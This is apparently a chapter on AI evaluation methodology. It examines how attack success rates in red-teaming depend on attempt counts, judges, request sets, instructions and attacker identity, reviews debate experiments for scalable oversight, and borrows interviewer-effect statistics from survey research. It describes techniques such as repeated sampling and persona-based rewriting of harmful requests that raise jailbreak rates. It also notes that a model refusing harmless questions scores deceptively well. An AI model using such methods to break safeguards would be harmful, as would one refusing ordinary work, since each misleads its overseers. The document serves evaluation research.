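Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if they estimate the same underlying quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons don't meet this condition. Such a comparison is like preferring a new drug because 65% of its patients were alive after two years, when 40% of patients on the old drug were alive after three.

Three things define the quantity: a distribution of requests *D*, a criterion of success *s*, and the conditions of the test *C*, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. In symbols,

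$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\, s(R, P) = 1 \;\middle|\; C \,\right]$$

Here *P* is a request drawn from the distribution *D*, which earlier sections called the target mix, and *R* is the response the attacker ends up with under conditions *C*. The criterion *s* equals 1 if that response counts as harmful.

If two companies use different requests, criteria or conditions, their rates may differ even when their models are equally safe. Testing more requests would not fix this.

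### One attempt or many

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to overlook. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

An attack that works once in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.01) has a probability of about 0.98 of working at least once in 392 independent tries (*K* = 392). If the evaluator allows that many tries and counts any success, the attack therefore appears to succeed almost every time.

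Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B. The researchers who ran that comparison had just invented one of the methods, which scored 89%, while an established method scored 31%. But the new method produced 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the established one produced only one. The published figures don't show how much of the 58-point gap came from the method and how much from the extra tries.

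Giving every model the same number of attempts removes that unfairness, but the number can still decide which model looks safer. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, A complies with 20% of requests and B with 1%. With 392 attempts, A still complies with 20%, but B complies at least once with 98%. B's rate overtakes A's at 23 attempts. A company worried about casual misuse should prefer B, and one worried about persistent attackers should prefer A.

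Simply repeating requests can greatly increase the measured success rate of attacks on a model. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues put 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B once each and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same requests to it 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary widely, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. Their rate was 83%, while the best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had reached only 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

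### Requests that are not harmful

A high success rate can also mean that the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict. In the political activities category, they reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

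On a set like this, a sensible model can look dangerous. Suppose one model refuses the clear violation and answers the other nine requests, while a second model answers the violation and refuses the rest. If the judge counts every answer as a success for the attacker, the sensible model has an attack success rate of 90% and the other has 10%. A model that refuses everything, including the harmless questions, would have the lowest rate, 0%.

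The researchers classified the requests by their own reading of the policy, and others might sort the seven borderline requests differently. But the two harmless requests still add 20 points to the rate of any model that answers ordinary questions. An evaluator can easily catch this problem by reading the requests before the test and considering what a good response to each would be.

### Judges that disagree about harm

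The criterion of success also depends on the judge. If a judge correctly flags a share *t* of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give a harmful response to half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second model, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The evaluator therefore needs both error rates for each model, because a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

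Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found such a disagreement in practice. They had eight automated judges from published studies score the same responses, 520 from Llama 2 and 520 from Llama 3. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave Llama 2 the higher attack success rate (4.4% to 1.9%), while another, OpenAI's moderation tool, gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7% to 3.5%). A human reader found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance.

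The moderation tool went wrong largely because it received each response without the request. It flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that the human reader considered harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The other six judges scored the two models within a point of each other, and the HarmBench gap was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Only one person labelled the responses, and both models are old. Still, a paper that used only the moderation tool would have reported a significant difference that the human reader did not find.

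Many researchers don't state what they count as harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what was harmful.

### What the instructions ask for

An evaluator also shapes the requests by telling red-teamers what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some asked for bad behaviour of any kind, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories.

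To measure how much this matters, the researchers took five sets of instructions written for people by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the red-teamer and produced 100 attacks from each version. The targets were five open-weight models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. Of the 22,500 results, 20,812 were usable, and about 17% of the attacks succeeded.

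A typical shift in the area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical shift in the target model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of which area of harm to focus on matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

There are too few data to support that conclusion. A "typical shift" here is one standard deviation, estimated from only three areas of harm and five models. If the effects follow a bell curve, a rough 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.8 for the area of harm and from 1.2 to 2.2 for the model, so the area could matter much more than the model or much less. Two of the five models were also versions of the same small Mistral model, and a more varied group would probably have differed more.

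The area of harm, the model and everything the researchers recorded about the instructions together account for about 10% of the variation. The rest comes from particular attacks, combinations of factors that the analysis leaves out, and chance.

No human red-teamers took part, although the instructions were written for them. People may skim the instructions, get bored or have a better idea, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, once as the attacker and once as the target.

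The factor of 1.24 affects rankings mostly when companies write their own instructions for red-teamers. A company that directs its red-teamers to an easy area of harm will report a higher rate than a rival that picks a hard one. If red-teamers get the same instructions for every model, the ranking changes only if those instructions affect some models more than others. The analysis behind the 1.24 assumes they affect all models equally.

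The results for individual models suggest that the wording of the instructions can change the gap between two models. When the instructions mentioned only harm to autonomy in general, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time against Mistral Small and 23.8% against an older, smaller Mistral model. When the instructions named one specific harm to autonomy, the rates were 21.4% and 9.7%. The gap grew from about 3 points to about 12, although the models' order stayed the same. Each rate is based on about 500 attacks, so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

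Smaller details of the instructions may matter as well. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). This evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing the five original sets with each other, and they also differed in other ways. Evaluators who publish a success rate should include the instructions, or at least describe them if the full text could help attackers.

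### Who does the asking

Red-teamers differ in skill and in how much they do. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, and some were much better than others at getting harmful responses. The researchers assigned people to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, so the design did not direct better attackers to any model. The main results also held after the researchers adjusted statistically for who made each attack. Those models are long out of date, but random assignment is still good practice. If one company hires specialists and another hires crowdworkers, the difference in skill affects the attack success rates measured for their models.

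Who the red-teamers are may also affect which failures they find. Weidinger and colleagues tested this with 225 red-teamers and one unnamed chatbot. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a group, they assigned half of the conversations to members of that group and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of conversations and outsiders in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Outsiders were slightly more successful at getting it to break the specific rule they had been told to target (29% versus 26%, *p* = 0.30).

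Identity more clearly affected how people judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group considered the rule broken in 45% of conversations, and outsiders in 39%. Weidinger and colleagues studied only one chatbot, so they could not test whether a different group of red-teamers would have ranked models differently.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with human participants, has the same limitation. In it, 20 South Koreans who had attended regional universities tried to elicit prejudiced responses about graduates of those universities. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 of them successful. Many of the attempts drew on discrimination the participants had experienced or feared in job interviews, dating and private tutoring, situations an outsider might not think to test.

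This worked well as a search for failures, but the 63% success rate can't be used to rank models. The participants chose which model to attack, and 16 of the 20 attacked ChatGPT. They also judged their own attempts, with no outside judges for comparison. Kim and colleagues report that most participants struggled at the start and improved quickly after their first success, so a longer session would probably have produced a higher rate. The participants' distress also rose significantly during the 45-minute task.

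The best recent evidence that the asker can change a ranking comes from simulated people. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, started from a shared pool of up to 150 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rewrite them for six target models. In some runs, GPT-4o wrote as an invented person. These are the success rates, in per cent, without a persona and with two of the four fixed ones:

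| Target model | No persona | Political consultant | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 16 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 18 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 22 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 26 | 31 |

GPT-4o looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro without a persona (11% versus 18%), but less safe with the historian persona (28% versus 21%). Across all six models, the ranking with the historian has almost no correlation with the ranking without a persona (about 0.03). The consultant persona raised every rate but kept the models in the same order, except that it separated two that had tied. The other two personas, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, changed the order less than the historian did.

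One persona in four produced a very different ranking, which shows that such changes can happen but not how often they would with real people. Deng and colleagues warn that their personas fall far short of human experience and can be stereotypical. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, judged them and was one of the targets, so some of its results may reflect self-bias.

### Giving every model the same requests

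An evaluator can remove many of these differences by giving every model the same fixed set of requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, so that no model faces more skilled attackers or an easier area of harm. The evaluator can then detect a difference with fewer requests by comparing the models' results on each one, and can repeat the test when a new model comes out.

The shared set still has its own mix of requests, and a ranking based on it holds only for that mix. If the requests are attacks that worked on one model, that model will look worse than it should, as with the filtered tests in the previous section. Developers can also train their models to refuse the requests in a public set without making the models safer against new requests, much as they can practise on Arena's prompts.

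A fixed set of prompts also doesn't test how a model handles a determined attacker, who will adapt after a refusal. Some models may withstand this better than others. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment that compared fixed prompts with adaptive attacks. Forty people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings that gave it different amounts of computation for reasoning. The order was random, and the red-teamers did not know which setting they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts for each setting and recorded how many attempts the red-teamers had needed. They also tested how well prompts from one setting worked at another.

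In live attacks, the model took the most attempts to break at the highest computation setting. On the 80 transferred prompts, the three highest settings gave similar results. An evaluator who used only live attacks would have concluded that the top setting was the safest, while one who used only the transferred prompts would have concluded that computation beyond the third setting brought little benefit. The transfer test could also have missed a modest difference because it used only 80 prompts.

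Ganguli and colleagues reported a similar conflict in 2022. In their earlier tests with fixed prompts, a language model produced less toxic text when it first received examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. When crowdworkers attacked it freely, the examples made no clear difference. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the live attacks.

Weidinger and colleagues developed a procedure that falls between using a fixed set of prompts and letting people attack freely. Software wrote instructions for each conversation by randomly choosing a rule to break, how hard to push, a type of use and, for some rules, a group to target. The red-teamers chose the topic and wording and could react to the chatbot's answers. If used on several models, the procedure would test each for the same mix of harms over many conversations. But people can keep only a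 few requirements in mind at once, and specialists may find that the instructions keep them from using their expertise.

An evaluator with the budget should use both live attacks and a shared set of requests. Red-teamers, randomly assigned to models, can first attack each model freely for the same length of time. The evaluator can then write new requests of the kinds that caused any model to fail, remove the harmless ones and give the rest to every model. The live attacks show how much effort it takes to break each model, and the shared set shows how often each one fails on the same requests. If the two methods rank the models differently, a company whose users will mostly ask once should rely on the shared set, tested with one attempt per request. A company that expects determined attackers should give more weight to the live results.

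## Choosing the questions for debates

Someone who knows less than an AI model can't easily tell when its answer is wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge should reach the truth as long as lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Developers could then use the judge's decisions to train models on questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

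Most experiments on debate compare ways of supervising models by measuring how often the judge picks the right answer after a debate, with some other kind of help, or with no help. The gap formula still applies, so if debate helps with some kinds of question and not with others, the mix of questions determines how much it appears to help.

The researcher chooses the question for debate, usually along with a right and a wrong answer. During the debate, the judge may question the debaters, and the debaters may question each other. Most of the evidence concerns the researcher's choice.

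### Debates about short stories

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept only questions with a wrong answer that hurried readers had often chosen or that careful readers had considered the best decoy. Freelance writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and attached excerpts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story on screen. The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

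In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges still did no better than with excerpts alone.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could read it and reveal short quotations that software marked as genuine. Most readers got the questions wrong when given 45 seconds, and all readers got them right with unlimited time. The researchers also left out questions that a sentence or two could settle. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

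Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions, again hid the story, and replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers. These are the judges' accuracies in per cent:

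| Experiment | Judges | No debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People who could skim the story | 75 | – | 72 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People without the story | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People without the story | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People without the story | 60 | 78 | 88 |
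| Khan and colleagues | Models without the story | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Unaided people's 60% accuracy was measured on a separate batch of 24 questions, because no judge could see the same question twice. A harder batch could have lowered that figure, but probably not by much, since Khan and colleagues ran several trials with different batches and accuracy after debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

### Varying the questions

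Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the same protocols on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat the judge's unaided answers when the debaters had an article hidden from the judge, though not the answers of a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over unaided answers. A researcher who tested only the reading tasks would therefore conclude that debate helps, while one who tested only mathematics and logic might conclude that it makes little difference.

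Kenton and colleagues also generally paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, whereas the earlier short-story experiments had used the most tempting wrong answer. A random wrong answer is often easier to rule out without a debate, so holding one makes less difference.

### Experiments since 2025

Newer experiments have tested whether debate helps when no text is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose and defend a solution to a problem while a second, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers looked for the hardest problems whose solutions software could check, and chose 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

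They compared this with a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and never has to argue for one it considers false. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. On the puzzles, debate raised this score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and by 15.7 points with two versions of Claude Opus. On the programming problems, debate raised it by 14.0 points for one pair of Qwen models (7.3 with a simpler prompt) but made no clear difference for two other pairs.

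Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own questions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote ten pairs of true and false claims about each of ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges in the short-story experiments had no opinion about a story they hadn't read, but in this study the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. That is closer to what a supervisor might bring to a disputed question.

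People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. This rise was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The two groups also started at different levels, and with roughly a hundred people in each, the 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance.

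### Whether question choice explains the disagreement

The 2022 and 2023 experiments drew their questions from the same collection, so the subject matter can't explain why debate failed in 2022 and worked in 2023. A more likely explanation is that the story was hidden from the judges in 2023. The 2022 judges could skim it and already got 75% right, and the debaters could tell them little that they couldn't look up themselves.

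But the hidden story can't be the whole explanation, because the later judges saw less of the story and still got more questions right. Michael and colleagues point out that their debates, unlike the earlier ones, could continue until the judge was satisfied and let the judge ask questions. They also selected the questions slightly differently. All these changes came at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

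Studies that vary the questions and keep the rest fixed are more informative. The comparison across the nine tasks is the broadest example, and its results suggest that debate beats an unaided judge mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Differences in subject could also have contributed, but that is less likely because GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, supplied tasks both with and without a hidden article.

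Difficulty seems to matter less. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that on easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 73.5% after a consultancy. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 56.7%. Accuracy was about 17 points lower on the hard questions, but debate led by 9 points on both sets.

Double consultancy is a stricter comparison for debate. The judge hears a separate consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't reply to each other. Debate led this method by 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. A test of only easy questions would suggest that replies add nothing, although confirming a difference of a few points takes many questions.

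The choice of wrong answer also had a limited effect. In the single-turn experiment, arguments lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting, and by 4.6 points when only careful readers had.

**The debaters' skill** explains some of the disagreement better than the questions do. Michael and colleagues found that debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 debaters, while Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage with GPT-4 Turbo on much the same kind of question. When Khan and colleagues had debaters of different strengths argue the same questions, judges were more accurate after debates between the more persuasive ones. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

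**The judge** also matters. Carro and colleagues showed the same set of debates to people and to several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models had far less room to improve than the human judges. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief, so that they also started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 1.5.

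Debate helped one pair of models but not two others on the same programming problems, which is the clearest evidence that the choice of questions doesn't explain everything. However, the proposers wrote different solutions, so the judges did not all face the same decisions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairs of models, this is more a promising hypothesis than an established rule.

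Whether a protocol works better than debate can depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative to debate in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. The same models advised every judge, but the alternative did 6.3 points better than debate on average with the weakest judge and 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger ones.

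The method that debate is compared with can also decide the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues call ordinary consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes several replacements, including open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A study that compared debate only with ordinary consultancy would have found a benefit on all nine tasks.

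The choice of questions therefore explains part of the disagreement, mainly because it determines whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Anyone who wants to know whether debate would help people review code should test it on code, with the models that would be used in practice, and show the judges everything a reviewer would normally see.

### Questions during the debate

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, even though questions can direct the debaters to whatever the judge is unsure about. Model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate. Michael and colleagues still let the judge ask questions, because in early trials debates without them were confusing and often ended too soon.

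The judge's questions matter more in consultancy, where no opponent brings up missing evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of the wrong decisions after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, compared with 52% in the earlier experiment with human consultants. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore partly tests how well the judges ask questions.

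The judges working with Michael and colleagues learned from experience to ask for more of the text around a particular quotation, and to ask for evidence *against* the other answer. If they asked for evidence in its favour, a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none.

None of the debate experiments described above included formal cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other and expects a direct answer. The debaters could challenge each other in their speeches, but often did so poorly. Judges gave human debaters 2.5 and GPT-4 1.6 on a five-point scale for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments. Khan and colleagues examined debates that led to wrong decisions, and in about a quarter of them, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to the other side.

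Cross-examination might make such failures rarer, but it would also let the debaters choose some of the questions. A skilled questioner could expose a false claim or spend the time on a minor weakness in a true one. An experiment would need to compare the same debates with and without cross-examination to find out which happens more often.

### Ranking models by having them debate

Some evaluators use debates to rank the debaters. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), an examiner model writes questions like those of ordinary users, two models debate over several rounds, and a committee of models picks the winner. The committee makes the result less dependent on one judge's preferences, and agreement among its members rose by 11% after they discussed the debates. But the committee can't correct the examiner's choice of topics. (An examiner related to one of the contestants could also introduce self-bias.)

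After the opening question, each model also has to respond to what its opponent says, so two models that start with the same question may face different difficulties.

Chen and colleagues compared Auto-Arena's ranking of ten models with the ranking from LivingArena, their tournament in which models question each other. The rank correlation was practically zero (−0.018), but with only ten models, the underlying correlation could be as high as about 0.6. The tournaments also reward different abilities and use different judges, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the questions alone.

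When a debate assigns sides, a model may win because it got the easier one. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, but this was less of a problem when the wrong answer was plausible. The choice of question therefore affects how fair the debate is.

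The outcome of a debate also depends on how confident the audience already is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models that argued for a falsehood were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth, while truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. The paper also suggests that models may argue better for positions they are biased towards. If so, two models with different biases would have different advantages when arguing the same side.

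### What swapping sides can and can't correct

The usual remedy is to hold each debate twice, with the models exchanging sides. Suppose that on a given topic model A argues the two sides with quality *a*₁ and *a*₂, and model B with quality *b*₁ and *b*₂. A's average lead over the two debates is

$$\frac{(a_1 - b_2) + (a_2 - b_1)}{2} = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} - \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}$$

For example, a judge might give A 70 points for supporting a sugar tax and 60 for opposing it, and give B 68 and 58. A wins by 12 points when it supports the tax and loses by 8 when it opposes it. Averaging the two results cancels the 10-point advantage of supporting the tax and leaves A ahead by 2 points, which is the gap between their scores for the same side.

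Swapping sides does not remove a weakness that one model has on only one side. If B kept conceding when it opposed the tax and scored 40 instead of 58, A's average lead would grow to 11 points. That result is fair for judging which model can argue any position, but misleading for judging which one reasons better, because B may have conceded out of honesty.

When models swap sides and the evaluator counts only wins, a one-sided topic can hide the difference between them. If whoever argues that the Earth is round always wins, each model wins once and they tie, however unequal they are. Swapping sides also doesn't remove an advantage in subject knowledge. If model A knows more about tax law than model B, it may win tax law debates from both sides, so a contest with many tax law topics will still favour A.

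Judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues therefore had model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time. Controlling for both problems requires two debates per topic, each judged in both orders.

Repeating a topic reduces the influence of luck in any one debate, but it can't make up for having too few topics. Suppose A's lead varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation σ_T, and luck adds a standard deviation σ_D to each pair of swapped debates. With *T* topics and *R* pairs on each, the variance of A's average lead is

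$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{TR}$$

Repeating debates on the same topics shrinks only the second term. If σ_T is 20 points and σ_D is 60, then 200 pairs of debates give a standard error of 7.6 points when spread over 10 topics and 4.7 points when spread over 100.

An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually have the models debate each topic twice, switching sides the second time, and add new topics before repeating any further. Publishing the results by topic and side would show readers which topics were one-sided and whether a model's losses came mainly from positions it argued badly.

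## Spreading the questions over many askers and measuring their effect

A hundred more prompts from the same writer add less information than a hundred from new writers. Every writer has favourite subjects, a usual level of difficulty and a way of phrasing things, and these can suit one model better than another. An evaluator who wants a result that would hold for other people's questions needs several writers and a way to measure how much the result depends on who wrote the prompts. Survey researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1940s, because interviewers influence the answers they collect.

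### Interviewer effects in surveys

Two interviewers who read out the same questionnaire can get different answers. One may skip some answer options, and the other may explain an unclear word in a way that hints at a reply. The interviewer effect is the variation in answers that comes from who asked the questions. West and Blom's 2017 research synthesis, *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, covers such effects at every stage of a survey, from recruiting respondents to processing their answers, though the asking stage matters most here.

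Researchers express the size of the effect as ρ, the variance between interviewers divided by the total variance of the answers. It ranges from 0, when it makes no difference who asked, to 1, when everyone who spoke to the same interviewer gave the same answer. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02.

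Even a small ρ matters when each interviewer questions many people. If each conducts *m* interviews, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor known as the design effect, which Leslie Kish applied to interviewers in 1962:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ρ = 0.02 and 50 interviews per interviewer, the design effect is 1.98, and standard errors are about 40% larger. A survey of 1,000 people is then about as informative as one of 505 people who each had a different interviewer.

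Interviewer effects are much larger in some surveys. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* describes a study in Zambia in which 16 interviewers each questioned at least 60 women. Differences between interviewers accounted for one sixth of the variance in answers on average, and almost a third for questions about psychological ill-health and violence. With 60 interviews each and a ρ of one sixth, the design effect is 10.8, so 960 interviews give about as much precision as 89 independent ones.

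The size of ρ depends on the question and the setting. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared 31,270 estimates from 28 European countries and found that questions about attitudes and questions late in the interview were especially susceptible to interviewer effects. According to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, interviewers accounted for about 1% of the variance in answers about contraceptive use in Indonesia and the Philippines, but between 3% and 25% in Kenya and Malawi. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate ρ rather than take it from someone else's study.

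### Standardised and conversational interviewing

The usual way to reduce interviewer effects is standardised interviewing. Interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer in the respondent's words, and follow up an inadequate answer without suggesting a better one. The disadvantage is that a respondent who misunderstands the question gets little help.

Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, compared this method with flexible interviewing, which let interviewers explain what a question meant. Respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, so the researchers knew the right answers. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate when the question clearly fitted the fictional situation. When the fit was unclear, flexible interviewing raised accuracy by almost 60%, but the interviews took much longer.

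In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) used a national face-to-face survey to test whether giving interviewers more freedom increases the differences between them. Flexible interviewing improved the answers. It rarely increased ρ, and then only slightly.

Replacing the interviewer with an AI model doesn't guarantee a standardised interview. In a small classroom study, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (*AI Conversational Interviewing*, 2024) gave GPT-4 and student interviewers the same guidelines. The researchers counted an average of 72 departures per interview by the model and 64 by the students. The model more often failed to follow up unclear answers, while the students more often suggested answers. With only 11 interviews, the averages are too close to tell which followed the guidelines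 more closely.

### Random assignment of interviewers

If one interviewer works in a rich suburb and another in a poor one, their results will differ even if neither influences the answers. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis solved this problem in 1946 with interpenetrating subsamples, a method that *Sample survey theory and methods* describes in its history of the field. The researcher splits the sample at random and gives each interviewer one part. Each interviewer then has a small sample of the same population, so if their averages differ by more than chance would explain, the excess comes from the interviewers.

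Suppose half of the population would answer yes to a question, and each interviewer asks 50 people. By chance alone, the share of yes answers would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across interviewers. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, the variance due to the interviewers themselves is roughly 0.10² − 0.07² = 0.005. Dividing this by 0.25, the total variance of a yes-or-no answer with an even split, gives a ρ of about 0.02.

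When a survey has few interviewers, their influence can outweigh every other source of error. The US Census Bureau avoided the problem in 1960 by having people fill in their own forms and return them by post.

Random assignment is easy by telephone but expensive when interviewers have to travel. For a German survey on fear of crime, Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, arranged for interviewers from different survey firms to work independently in the same areas. Assigning each interviewer to several distant areas would have cost too much, and the firms lost money even on the simpler design. (One interviewer refused to return to an area after someone stole his hubcaps.)

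The analysis covered 264 interviewers, two in each of 132 areas. People in the same area often give similar answers. On average across 118 items, interviewers accounted for 77% of this clustering and the areas for 23%, although researchers usually attribute it to neighbours being alike. Home ownership was an exception, since it depended almost entirely on the area. The two interviewers in each area came from different firms, so some of the 77% may reflect differences between the firms.

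### Prompt writers compared with interviewers

An evaluator can copy Mahalanobis's method by recruiting several prompt writers and dividing the topics among them at random. Prompt writers are likely to influence results more than interviewers do, because they choose each question's details, difficulty and wording, while interviewers read out questions someone else wrote. The survey median of 0.02 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the writers' effect.

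Because a model can start every conversation afresh, repeating the questioning 20 times takes only some extra computing. This makes it practical to use a crossed design, in which every model answers every writer's prompts.

Crossing, in which every writer tests every model, removes much of the writers' influence. Suppose some writers ask harder questions than others, so that a model's average score varies between writers with a standard deviation of 10 points. If ten writers test model A and ten others test model B, this variation alone gives the gap between the models' scores a standard error of 4.5 points. If all 20 writers test both models, the difficulty of each writer's questions affects both scores and cancels out of the gap, as the easiness of a single prompt did in Anand's decomposition.

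The tendency of one writer's questions to suit a particular model doesn't cancel out. In Xu and colleagues' translation tests, which used a small crossed design, whether Gemini or GPT-4.1 ranked higher depended on which model had written the test. An evaluator using a single writer would have seen only one ranking, with no sign that another writer could produce a different one.

### Running a crossed test

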